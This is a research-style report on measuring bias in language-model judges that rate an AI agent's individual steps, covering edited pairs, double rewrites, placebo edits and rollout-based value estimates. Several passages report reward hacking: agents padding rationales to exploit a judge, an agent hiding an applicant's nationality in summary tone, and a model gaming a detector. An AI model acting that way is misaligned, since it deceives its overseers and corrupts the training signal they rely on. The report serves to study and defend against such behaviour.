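# Controlled perturbation studies of bias in judges that rate an agent's steps

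## Judges that rate an agent's steps, and what counts as bias

A step-value judge is a language model that rates each step an AI agent takes by how much the step helps the task succeed later. Developers use these ratings to train agents, choose among candidate actions and find where a failed run went wrong. The ratings are less useful for all of these purposes if they depend on something other than a step's real worth, such as the length of the explanation attached to it. In controlled perturbation studies, researchers test for this by changing one surface feature of a step without changing its worth, then checking whether the rating changes. Most of these experiments so far have used lines of mathematical reasoning or verdicts on whole agent runs, so their results apply only partly to ratings of single agent actions.

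### An agent, its steps and its judge

An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room in Lisbon for the nights of 12 and 13 March, at no more than €120 a night, with free cancellation. The agent searches a booking site for those dates and finds forty hotels. It writes "Some of the cheap rooms may be non-refundable, so I will filter for free cancellation first" and applies the filter, which leaves eleven. It opens the page of a hotel at €105, fills in the guest's details and pays. The task succeeds if, at the end, there is a booking that meets all the user's conditions.

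A step is an action together with any explanation the agent gives for it. That explanation is called a rationale, though papers often call it chain of thought. The sentence about non-refundable rooms is a rationale. The trajectory is the full record of the run, with observations, rationales and actions in order. In mathematics, a step is one line of a written solution.

To rate the filter step, a step-value judge receives the user's request, some or all of the trajectory, and a question such as "did this action help?", and returns a number. The judge may be a general-purpose language model with a suitable prompt or a process reward model (PRM), which is trained to score each step of a solution rather than only its final answer. According to *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), developers first trained PRMs on step labels from people or on the results of running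 a model onward from each step, and later built versions for agents. The agent versions remain scarce. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes PRMs as mostly a product of mathematical reasoning research, partly because step labels for agent runs are so expensive to collect.

### Why anyone wants step ratings

Agents are usually trained on a single signal at the end of a run, based on whether the task succeeded or failed. This gives little information about which steps mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of this "credit assignment" problem, puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64. Many training methods give every step in a run the same credit, so in a failed run, dozens of correct steps can each get the same penalty as one wrong tool call at turn 3. In the hotel example,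 a rejected card at the last step would count against the filter step, even though the filter was sensible.

Step ratings can spread the credit more sensibly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, trained a small agent on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and had a commercial model called JEV score every action. The wording of the question mattered. When they showed JEV the whole trajectory and asked whether each action helped achieve the goal, the agent completed 82.9% of test tasks, against 72.8% for training on outcomes alone (a baseline they took from earlier work). When they asked instead whether the task would succeed, the agent completed only 69.3%, worse than with no judge. With the whole run visible, the answer to the second question is the same for every action, because it depends only on how the run ended.

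A judge's scores also depend on how much of the trajectory it receives. In one run, the task was to put a heated mug in a cabinet, and the agent first put it there cold. Given only the history up to each action, JEV scored that premature placement at 0.79 and the later trip to the microwave at 0.23. Given the full run, it scored them at 0.60 and 0.50. A finding of bias therefore applies to a judge that is asked a particular question and shown a particular amount of the run, and it may not hold when either changes.

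Some training schemes rely even more heavily on the judge. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, in which an agent learns only from the reward for its current step, and that reward includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The purpose is to remove the incentive for multi-step cheating, such as writing weak tests first so that poor code passes them later. The forecast has to come from judgement alone. When Farquhar and colleagues instead computed it by running a frozen agent to the end of a loan-approval task, the cheating returned, as the trained agent learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries.

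Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA does not protect against a single step that earns a high rating it does not deserve, and that letting the agent argue for its action before the rating can make this more likely. A judge that overrates steps that come with well-written rationales would therefore be a serious problem for MONA, the scheme that depends most on the judge.

### True value, and how it differs from correctness

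To call a rating too high, one needs to know what the step was worth. The true value of a step is the probability that a stated agent, continuing from just after the step, completes the task:

V(s) = P(success | state s, continuing agent π)

Here s is the state just after the step, which consists of the trajectory so far and the condition of everything the agent acts on. The agent that continues from s is π. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses the same quantity for agent actions and calls it the expected future success probability.

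The formula is a special case of "value" in reinforcement learning, which is the expected sum of future rewards. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) explain the reduction for written reasoning in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Structural Prior Injection*. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and late rewards count as much as early ones. The sum is therefore 1 or 0, so its expected value is the probability of success. It also follows that the value of a state is the average of the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

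That average makes it easy to see why the continuing agent belongs in the definition. Suppose the hotel agent types 13 and 14 March by mistake, and that a payment for the wrong nights is final. A careful agent rereads the order summary and fixes the dates 90% of the time; a hasty one does so 20% of the time. Once the dates are right, either agent completes the booking 90% of the time. Then:

- careful agent: V = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.81
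- hasty agent: V = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.18

The typing error is the same in both lines. A rating of 0.8 is about right as a forecast for the careful agent but far too high for the hasty one.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that a very strong model can finish a mathematics problem from either a good step or a bad one, so the two steps have nearly the same value under that model. Their values are also nearly the same under a very weak model, because it fails from both.

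A step's correctness, unlike its value, does not depend on which agent continues. The wrong dates are still wrong even though the careful agent's repairs give that step a value of 0.81. Filtering for free cancellation was correct, but if the continuing agent stalls at the payment form nineteen times in twenty, the value of the state after that step is 0.05. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, found both mismatches when they used success rates as a stand-in for correctness in mathematics. Some wrong steps earned high labels because the model later corrected itself, and some sound steps earned low ones because it later failed.

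Researchers have not always kept the two apart. Developers often train PRMs on success rates and then expect them to find errors, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured what that costs. Their PRM trained on 860,000 solutions with success-rate labels scored 40.1 on a test of locating the first wrong step in a solution. One trained on about 264,000 samples with human labels scored 56.5. (The score is an average F1, which combines catching errors with clearing sound solutions, out of 100.)

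The gap between value and correctness may often be narrower for agents than in mathematics. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, observe that tool errors frequently have irreversible effects, such as a sent email or a deleted file, which an agent cannot repair by continuing. Still, a judge asked for value and a judge asked for correctness have different right answers, so a study that asks for one but scores against the other will report errors the judge did not make.

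"How much a step helps" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the value after the step or the change in value the step caused. Setlur and colleagues favour the change, which they call progress. In their illustration, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and another raises it by 0.20, yet the harmful step ranks higher on value alone because it started from a better position. The choice matters less in perturbation studies, because both versions of an edited step start from the same position, so any difference in value after the step is also a difference in progress.

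### Random error, leniency and bias

Ratings can differ from the true value in several ways. A judge that rates the filter step five times might return 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. This scatter is random error, and averaging over repeated calls removes most of it. A judge with general leniency adds the same amount, such as 0.2, to every step, including both the sensible filter and the mistyped dates. A judge with a bias towards a feature adds to the rating based on something that has no bearing on the step's value. For instance, it might add 0.2 to any step whose rationale is longer than three sentences and nothing to the rest.

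The first two can be large in practice. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve model judges score student essays. In the Portuguese set, marked from 0 to 1,000, all twelve correlated about equally well with human marks (between 0.47 and 0.56), yet the harshest and the most generous differed by 219 points on average. A constant offset does not affect a correlation. Averaging repeated calls made each judge's score steadier but not as accurate as a second human marker's, since averaging does not remove an offset. Essays are very different from agent actions, but judges can be lenient when rating agent steps as well. Fan and colleagues compared model judges with human labels of helpful, neutral and harmful for steps by tool-using agents. Both of the judges they examined in detail rated steps "helpful" too often, whatever the human label was.

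We can't tell from the counts whether the surplus of "helpful" verdicts is bias in the sense of a perturbation study. The surplus might be spread evenly or fall mainly on steps with confident explanations, and a table of human labels against model labels looks much the same either way.

Liu and colleagues subtract the average score for a task from each action's score before using it in training, so adding 0.2 to every score doesn't change what the agent learns. But if the judge adds 0.2 only for long rationales, a bias remains after the subtraction whenever some steps have long rationales and others don't, and training consistently rewards the agent for writing more.

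### Why a correlation with length proves little

Longer steps may deserve higher scores, so finding that they score higher across many rated steps doesn't by itself show a length bias. For example, a step may have a longer rationale because the agent compared three hotels before choosing, and that comparison may raise the chance of a valid booking.

In the pairs of generated texts behind *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer text was also the better one 99.3% of the time, so no analysis of the original ratings could show whether a judge was responding to quality or to word count.

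A correlation between length and score does not by itself show that a judge is biased toward longer answers. In Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, the correlation is strong but the bias seems to be absent. Six model judges graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the judge. But the answers came from two model families, one writing about 230 characters per answer and the other about 520, and their average scores were nearly equal, at 0.875 and 0.868. Lin's explanation is that, within a question, the answer that covers more of the required points is both longer and better. These judges had a marking guide, usually with the official answer. Judges of agent steps seldom have anything like that, so Lin's result is no reason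 to assume that they are free of length bias.

Correlations may also hide a bias. Fan and colleagues found that failed runs took more steps than successful ones in three of their four task sets. They counted steps, not words, but long rationales may also be more common in runs that are going badly. If so, a judge could overrate long rationales and still show no correlation between length and rating, because the lower quality of the steps they accompany would offset the bias.

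Changing the text directly avoids this problem. *RATE* (2024) tested reward models for ordinary text and found much larger apparent effects of length when it compared responses that had a feature with responses that lacked it than when it rewrote the responses to change that feature. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded and truncated whole responses. Padding adds words without content, so a judge of quality should be indifferent to it or slightly prefer the original. Truncation removes content, so the same judge should prefer the complete response. Three judges favoured the padded version, by 0.24 to 0.44 on the paper's index, and a fourth leaned slightly against it, at −0.12. All four picked the complete response over the truncated one at least 88% of the time. The three judges that favoured padding could therefore recognise completeness, but they also rewarded length that added no content.

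The same design applies to an agent's steps. Researchers take a real step and edit one feature, such as the length of its rationale, without changing the step's true value. They check that the value is unchanged by running the agent onward from both versions or by having people label them. Then they compare the judge's two ratings.

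## What a comparison of edited pairs measures

Apart from random error, a judge can rate the two versions of an edited step differently for three reasons. Suppose it rates the filter step from the hotel example at 0.60 with a one-sentence rationale and at 0.70 with a four-sentence one. The judge may be rewarding length itself. The edit may have changed something besides length, such as the tone. Or the longer rationale may have made the step more useful, in which case the higher rating is correct. Only the first is a length bias, and most of the method in these studies is meant to separate it from the other two.

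### The causal quantity

Write Y(1) for a step with the feature under test, Y(0) for the same step without it, and R for the judge's rating. The effect of the feature on the rating is

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

where E is the average over a set of steps. Within each pair the task, the history and the action are the same, and only the feature differs. An agent's log never contains both versions, because the agent wrote either the long rationale or the short one. Researchers have to make the missing version themselves, and that is where most of the trouble starts.

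The effect is a bias only to the extent that the step's true value, V, does not account for it:

bias = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))] − E[V(Y(1)) − V(Y(0))]

Suppose the longer rationale raises the agent's chance of booking the room from 0.60 to 0.64, which can happen because the agent reads its own rationale when it continues. Then 0.04 of the 0.10 rating shift is justified and the remaining 0.06 is bias. R and V must be on the same scale to be subtracted, so for a judge that scores from 1 to 10, researchers must first work out how many points a given change in success probability should be worth. A value-preserving edit avoids this problem because the change in V is zero and the whole rating shift is bias.

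*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as unbiased if its expected score stays the same under any edit that preserves an answer's facts and logic. This definition works for answers to questions, but an edit to an agent's step could preserve the facts and logic of the rationale and still change what the agent does next.

Dropping the second term can make a bias look much larger than it is. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) edited chatbot responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then had both models and people choose between the versions. Models picked the version with list formatting 89.5% of the time, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people mostly liked the lists too. Language models acting as judges preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85%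 of the time, while people preferred it only about 50% of the time. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They gave preferences about chat responses, which are not true values, but the same subtraction applies.

An average can also hide a bias. If a judge adds 0.2 to the score for long rationales on search steps and subtracts 0.2 for them on payment steps, the average effect over equal numbers of the two kinds of step is zero.

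### Why comparing existing steps fails

Longer steps may deserve their higher ratings, so comparing existing steps with the feature (W = 1) and without it (W = 0) does not isolate its effect. The difference between their average ratings splits into two parts:

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0] = E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) | W = 1] + (E[R(Y(0)) | W = 1] − E[R(Y(0)) | W = 0])

The first part is the effect of the feature on the steps that have it. The part in brackets is the difference in rating that would remain if no step had the feature.

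For example, suppose steps with long rationales average 0.75 and steps with short ones average 0.60. The long-rationale steps also contain better actions, so they would still average 0.72 if their rationales were shortened. Length then accounts for 0.03 of the 0.15 gap, and the actions account for the other 0.12. Collecting more steps would not remove the 0.12, because it is a real difference between the two groups and not a sampling error.

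There is also no rule of thumb for correcting the simple comparison. In *RATE*, it exaggerated the effects of complexity and helpfulness as well as length, but understated the effect of positive sentiment. One reward model was a version designed to remove biases, including one towards length. The causal estimate showed a smaller improvement than the simple comparison did, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

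### The double rewrite

A language model can write the missing version, but even when told to make a rationale longer and change nothing else, it also fixes spelling, smooths the grammar and shifts the tone. A judge may respond to any of these changes.

An example in *RATE* uses a feature with no plausible effect on quality, whether a film review starts with a vowel. The researchers put typos into 30% of the words in reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews got a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the typos without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. Someone comparing the original with the rewrite would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers a review's reward by 2.0 points.

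A second rewrite solves the problem. GPT-4o changed the review back to start with a vowel, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's step. Take a step with a short, hastily written rationale and a judge that scores from 1 to 10:

- original, short rationale: 5.0
- rewritten with a long rationale: 6.2
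- rewritten back to a short rationale: 5.7

The single rewrite gives an estimated length effect of 6.2 − 5.0 = 1.2 points. The double rewrite, which doesn't use the original's rating, gives 6.2 − 5.7 = 0.5. The 0.7-point difference between these estimates is the gap between the two short versions, rated 5.7 and 5.0. The rewriter's tidying can explain that gap, but length can't.

In the vowel experiment, the estimates from the simple comparison and the single rewrite moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while those from the double rewrite stayed close to zero. The researchers also tested a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length, on film reviews resampled so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. The simple comparison gave badly wrong estimates, the single rewrite's estimates drifted slightly, and the double rewrite's did not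 move. The extra rewriting costs only about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

#### Adding a feature and removing it

The method estimates the effect separately for steps that started with the feature and steps that started without it. For the first group, it compares the second rewrite, which restores the feature, with the first, which removes it. For the second group, it compares the first rewrite, which adds the feature, with the second, which removes it again. The overall effect is the average of the two estimates, weighted by the size of each group. If the estimate is 0.1 for 100 steps that started with long rationales and 0.5 for 300 that started with short ones, the overall effect is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4.

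The two estimates can differ a good deal, and the overall figure may be the least useful of the three. A developer who worries that training will teach an agent to pad its short rationales needs the 0.5 estimate. If a developer instead plans to strip the rationales from steps before judging them, the relevant estimate is the one for steps with long rationales, which is 0.1.

#### Two assumptions, and how agent steps could break them

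The proof that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average requires two assumptions. One is that the rewriter's unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter fixes typos when lengthening a text, it should be just as likely to fix them when shortening one.

This is doubtful for rationales. A rewriter asked to lengthen one may add a new claim, such as "I have checked that the price includes tax". Asked to shorten one, it may drop a condition the agent meant to keep. The problem is worse when the feature is the presence of a rationale. The first rewrite deletes the sentence about non-refundable rooms, and the second has to invent a replacement with nothing to work from, so it could easily give a better reason than the agent had. There is also some evidence that rewriters are better at adding features than removing them. In *RewardExplainer* (2026),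 a model scored ordinary one-pass rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 for adding a feature and 7.97 for removing one.

The second assumption is that the unwanted changes affect the judge's score by the same amount whatever the rest of the text is like. Suppose instead that tidy writing adds 0.7 points to a short rationale's score but only 0.2 to a long one's. In the example above, the untidy long version would then have scored 6.0, so length would add 1.0 point in the agent's rough prose and 0.5 in the rewriter's polished prose. The double rewrite gives 0.5, which is correct only for the polished prose. A scale with a ceiling causes the same problem, since a step already rated 0.97 has almost no room to score higher.

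Rewriting agent steps also carries a risk that rewriting film reviews does not. If the rewriter sees the whole step, it may "correct" the action along with the prose, and changing a date in a booking form, for example, changes the step's true value. A simple precaution is to give the rewriter only the rationale and have a program copy the action unchanged.

### Value-preserving and value-lowering edits

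A judge that rated every step 0.6 would be useless, but it would pass any test made up only of value-preserving edits. So a study also needs value-lowering edits, such as replacing the right dates in the booking form with wrong ones, to check that the rating falls when it should.

These edits also help show how much a bias matters. If a long rationale adds 0.2 to a judge's score, and the same judge takes off only 0.3 for booking the wrong nights, then a long rationale can offset most of the penalty for a serious mistake.

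Value-lowering edits are also attractive because they seem to need no human labels. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) damages a good answer and treats the original as better by construction. For text, it uses five kinds of damage: cutting off the ending, shuffling sentences, corrupting numbers, deleting names and padding with repeated sentences. The judge compares each damaged answer with its original in both orders.

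KC reports results for one small judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, with ten reference answers in each of four languages. The judge picked the original in 81.5% of its decided verdicts in English and 66.0% in Swahili. In Swahili it gave the same verdict in both orders only 48% of the time. KC also reports that padding fooled the judge more often in Hindi (10 of 40 verdicts, or 25%) than in English (3 of 40, or 7.5%). Each language has only 40 of these verdicts, from ten answers, two levels of damage and two orders, which is too few to say much about Hindi.

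For agents, KC defines nine ways to edit a whole trajectory. Five damage tool calls by corrupting an argument, removing a required one, adding a meaningless one, swapping the tool's name or inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist. The other four drop a step, alter a tool's result, stop the run halfway or repeat steps. The paper gives no results for any of them. The edits are also meant for comparing trajectories in pairs, so any results would bear only indirectly on ratings of single steps.

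With agents, we can be less sure that the edited version is always worse. Dropping a redundant search from the hotel run loses nothing. Many tools ignore unrecognised arguments. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating the payment books a second room. If the agent continuing the run notices a corrupted argument and repairs it, the step is still incorrect, but its true value has hardly changed. Labels by construction are therefore safest for testing judges of correctness, and researchers who test a judge of value still have to check that the edit lowered the value.

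Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use the same contrast to train reward models. They generate pairs of answers that differ in one real quality, such as factual accuracy, and label the better one as preferred. They also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question, so that neither answer has merit, and label them as tied. Training on both kinds of pair improved average accuracy on a standard test of reward models by up to 5.4%.

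### Placebo edits

A model's output may change after an edit simply because the text is different. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that such changes can be mistaken for gender bias. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer almost as often, 14.1% of the time, when they paraphrased one sentence of each question and left the gender alone.

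The paraphrase is a placebo edit. On one medical question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of words changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore match each placebo in size to the edit it controls for. When they applied this method to an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for one writing style on the smaller of two models.

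An edit can change the model's output more than rerunning it on the same text does, but no more than a paraphrase does, so comparing the edit with reruns alone is not enough. In the same reanalysis, 14 of 24 comparisons passed the test against reruns, but 12 of those 14 failed the test against the paraphrase.

A strict control could also hide real effects. To check for this, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the model whether the patient was male. The answer flipped 87% of the time in the smaller model and 96% in the larger. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on the answer. Even so, if a feature's effect doesn't exceed the placebo's, that doesn't prove there is no bias. A paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning gives the placebo an effect of its own, so the feature's effect has to be larger to exceed it.

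These experiments tested models answering questions, but the same logic applies to judges. For a judge, the adjusted result is the rating shift from the real edit minus the shift from the placebo. What this result means depends on the placebo. Suppose the edit adds a 40-word explanation to a step that had none. If the placebo adds 40 words that only restate the user's request, the difference is the effect of explaining, separate from the effect of added length. With a light paraphrase as the placebo, the result would also include the effect of length.

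A placebo also has to be inert, which is hard to ensure. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small judges compare two paraphrases of the same summary, with credible-looking badges attached that carried no information. In three of the judges, nearly all the verdicts that changed moved towards the side the badge favoured. That share could be close to 100% even if few verdicts changed, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Still, the result suggests that a judge can treat a label as a credential even when the researcher considers it meaningless.

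The choice of measure also affects whether a comparison detects bias. Yang and colleagues gave a model short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the person's gender to female clearly shifted the model's internal odds towards nurse, but the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the placebo's, because the model was usually too confident for a small shift to change its answer. Numerical ratings can show a shift of that size, which is a good reason to record them rather than accept-or-reject verdicts.

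### Checking that the edit did what was intended

An edit can fail to change the intended feature, or it can also change others. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses an older set of rewrites meant to add either rich formatting or references to an answer, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer. A judge that prefers those versions may favor the emojis and headings or the extra content.

A model or a person can score how well each edit changed the intended feature. *RewardExplainer* does this for its own method, which guides the rewriter with evidence, and for random changes. Its method scored above 9 out of 10 for both adding and removing features, while random changes scored between 1.82 and 4.21, so the scorers could at least tell a purposeful edit from a random one. But these scores don't establish that everything else stayed the same. *RATE* acknowledges that there is no ground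 truth for this, so someone has to judge it by reading the rewrites.

It is often better to edit without a rewriter. Xu and colleagues made four of their seven kinds of edit by inserting a fixed sentence before or after an answer, which left the answer itself unchanged. For two of the kinds that needed rewriting, they had people confirm that the quality was the same. Agent steps suit mechanical edits because a program can delete a rationale, or move one in from another step, without changing the action.

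### Automated edits from 2024 to 2026

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CALM, an early automated system for such tests. It covers twelve biases, among them length, emotional tone, fake citations, majority opinion and the order of the answers. For most of them, a language model edits one answer or adds a sentence to the judge's instructions, and the judge compares the two answers again. CALM reports a robustness rate, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit, and a consistency rate, the share that stay the same when the judge is rerun with no edit.

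The effect of an edit is the difference between how often a judge keeps its verdict after the edit and how often it does so on a rerun with nothing changed. GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when one answer gained a fake citation and 85.6% on a rerun, so the citation had little effect. Claude 3.5 showed a large effect when the instructions included a claim about which answer most people preferred, keeping 61.0% of its verdicts, compared with 91.5% on a rerun.

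The six judges in the study are long out of date, but its design is still used and still has two weaknesses. First, a plain rerun does not serve as a placebo edit, for the reason Yang and colleagues found. Second, the robustness rate depends on how close the two answers were in quality before the edit. Ye and colleagues saw more bias on pairs of similar quality than on factual questions where one answer was plainly worse, and they suggest that a modest bias can't overturn a large difference in quality. A judge could therefore look robust because the answers in its test pairs differed widely in quality.

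Xu and colleagues asked seven judges for scores from 1 to 10, so they could measure both the direction and the size of a cue's effect. They edited answers to 4,500 questions with favourable and unfavourable versions of seven cues. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised them by an average of between 0.02 and 0.24 points, leaving out two that tended to lower scores. One of these two, a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful, lowered the average score Llama-3.1-8B gave on all nine benchmarks. A statement that the answer had been carefully revised raised it on all nine. Testing a feature in one direction therefore doesn't establish that its opposite has the opposite effect.

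Xu and colleagues also examined the activations of three of the judges, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model produces as it processes text. For each kind of bias, they found a consistent pattern of change in these numbers that separated edited answers from unedited ones. Adding the pattern while the judge read an unedited answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read an edited answer brought the score back close to normal. A random pattern of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, which rules out the explanation that any disturbance of that size would have moved the score as much.

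The activations also helped predict which edited answers a judge would mark down. On three benchmarks not used to fit the patterns, the prediction scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against about 0.63 for a model that used only the text. Xu and colleagues fitted the patterns to cases where the score had moved by at least two points. They claim only that the direction is enough to move scores, not that judges normally reach biased scores through it. Researchers using the method still need to measure true value, because it can show that a cue moves a judge but not that the cue deserved no weight.

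In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how typos and other surface noise affect judges. The judges read 3,822 short responses to questions such as which of two tired workers lacked stamina, and decided whether each response pointed to one person, the other or neither, rather than rating its quality. A response that pointed to either person counted as socially biased. With typos in roughly three words in ten, Llama-3.1-8B changed 240 verdicts from "neither" to one of the two people and only two the other way. Before the typos were added, it had given slightly more "neither" verdicts than verdicts for a person, but the difference was far too small to explain this imbalance. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four judges, changed 30 verdicts in one direction and 24 in the other, a difference consistent with chance.

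Noise evidently pushes a weak judge's verdicts more in one direction than the other, so its effect doesn't cancel out in an average, and researchers who measure average shifts in such a judge need a placebo. Ryu and colleagues did not have people confirm that the noisy text kept its meaning, but their rules never added or removed content words, and the strongest judge could evidently still read it.

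### When a surface cue predicts quality

A judge usually can't verify an action, so it has to rely on whatever evidence it has, which can include surface features. This is a good argument against counting every response to a surface feature as an error when the feature doesn't change the action's true value, as this report has done so far.

Suppose an agent writes careful rationales for half of its steps. The task succeeds 70% of the time after those steps and 50% of the time after the rest, so a judge with no other information should rate them 0.7 and 0.5. If a researcher deletes the careful rationales without changing the steps' true value, the ratings fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The study then reports a bias of 0.2, even though the judge's ratings are right on average for both kinds of step the agent actually produces. The same objection applies to some of the cues in *Inside the Unfair Judge*.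 For example, a judge that can't check an answer should rate it lower if 87% of reviewers found it unhelpful.

A rating shift doesn't prove that a judge is inaccurate on an agent's ordinary steps, but training the agent on the ratings can make them inaccurate. Writing a careful rationale is easier than choosing a better action, so the agent learns to write one for every step. Its actions are no better, and the task still succeeds 60% of the time overall, but the judge now rates every step 0.7. These ratings are too high and no longer separate good steps from bad ones.

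*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as the most common form of reward hacking and gives the same reason, that the surface trait is easier to produce than better reasoning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small example from legal reasoning. After training on a proxy for quality, a model showed more of the surface features the proxy rewarded on 84 held-out cases, but got fewer of the cases right. The model also gamed the score meant to detect this behavior. The example is extreme because the proxy consisted only of surface features. A judge that weighs them alongside other evidence should go wrong more slowly.

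Developers can check during training whether a model is learning to exploit its judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps with both the judge used for training and a stronger judge from a different model family. If one judge is merely more lenient, the gap between their scores stays constant. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning to exploit the training judge. This comparison would miss any bias that both judges share, but an edited pair could still reveal it.

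The cue can also stop indicating quality without any training. Srivastava and colleagues assume that the link between real qualities, such as accuracy, and the right score is stable, while the link between surface features and quality depends on who wrote and who labelled the text. Careful rationales may accompany good steps from one agent but not from another, and a developer who swaps agents would have no warning of the change.

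A separate question is whether judges give such cues the right weight. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the human comparisons used to train their reward models. When only one of two responses had list formatting, people chose that response 65.5% of the time, and when only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, so both features carried a little information about what people preferred. The judges' 89.5% preference for lists in edited pairs is not necessarily an overreaction, because a judge forced to choose between two otherwise equal responses should always choose the one more likely to be preferred, even if the odds are only 65 to 35. Numerical ratings are more informative here too, because a judge can express weak evidence as a small difference in ratings.

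Across the five features in the edited pairs, the reward model tended to choose the version with more of the feature (a correlation of 0.36), while people were slightly more likely to reject it (−0.12). With the content held roughly constant, these features were pulling the model away from human judgement.

How much such a bias matters depends on how the ratings are used. If a developer only wants to find where a failed run went wrong, and the agent never learns from the ratings, a judge that uses an informative cue may do better than one that ignores it. If the agent does learn from the ratings, as in MONA, training rewards it for producing the cue whether or not the step is good.

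## Estimating a step's true value by running the agent onward

An agent's log shows only one of the ways a run could have continued, so nobody can read a step's true value from it. Researchers estimate the value by restoring the state just after the step, letting the agent continue to the end, and noting whether the task succeeded. They do this K times, and the estimate is the share of runs that succeed. If the hotel agent makes a valid booking in 10 of 16 runs that start just after it applies the free-cancellation filter, the estimate is 10/16, or about 0.63.

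The restored state has to include both the text in the agent's context and the condition of the booking site. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a simulated back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. To restore a state, they replay every recorded action from the start and check that each observation is byte-for-byte identical to the original. The same agent then continues with the same settings, and a program compares the final refunds, emails and stock levels with the correct ones. No language model decides whether a run succeeded, which matters in a study of bias because a model grading the outcomes could share the bias under test.

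Most of the evidence on rollout estimates comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. In 2024 Wang and colleagues used these estimates to build Math-Shepherd, a large set of solution steps labelled without human annotators. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. A language model called the completer finishes the solution N times from a given step, and if M of the answers are correct, the estimate is M/N.

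### Soft and hard estimates

M/N is a soft estimate. Many developers use a hard estimate instead, which ignores how often the runs succeed:

- soft estimate = number of successful runs / K
- hard estimate = 1 if at least one run succeeds, otherwise 0

If one run in eight succeeds, the soft estimate is 0.125 and the hard estimate is 1.

The hard estimate is meant to measure correctness. If any run reached the right answer, the step presumably contained no fatal error. The estimate is nearly useless for comparing values. With eight runs, a step with a true value of 0.6 gets a hard estimate of 1 in 99.9% of cases, and a step with a true value of 0.3 gets one in 94%, so the estimate would usually miss an edit that halved the step's value. It also depends on the number of runs. A step with a true value of 0.05 gets a 1 about 34% of the time with 8 runs and about 96% of the time with 64.

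Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on hard and soft labels, with eight runs per step, and both scored 40.2 at locating the first wrong step in a solution. After they filtered out many unreliable labels, hard labels did substantially better. But that test measures how well a PRM finds errors, so the result doesn't support using hard estimates in a study of value.

### How many runs an estimate needs

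The standard error of a soft estimate is √(p(1−p)/K), where p is the true value and K is the number of runs. At p = 0.6 and K = 16, it is √(0.24/16), or about 0.12, which gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.24. Sixteen runs are therefore enough to distinguish a good step from a hopeless one, but not a value of 0.6 from 0.7. Halving the standard error requires four times as many runs.

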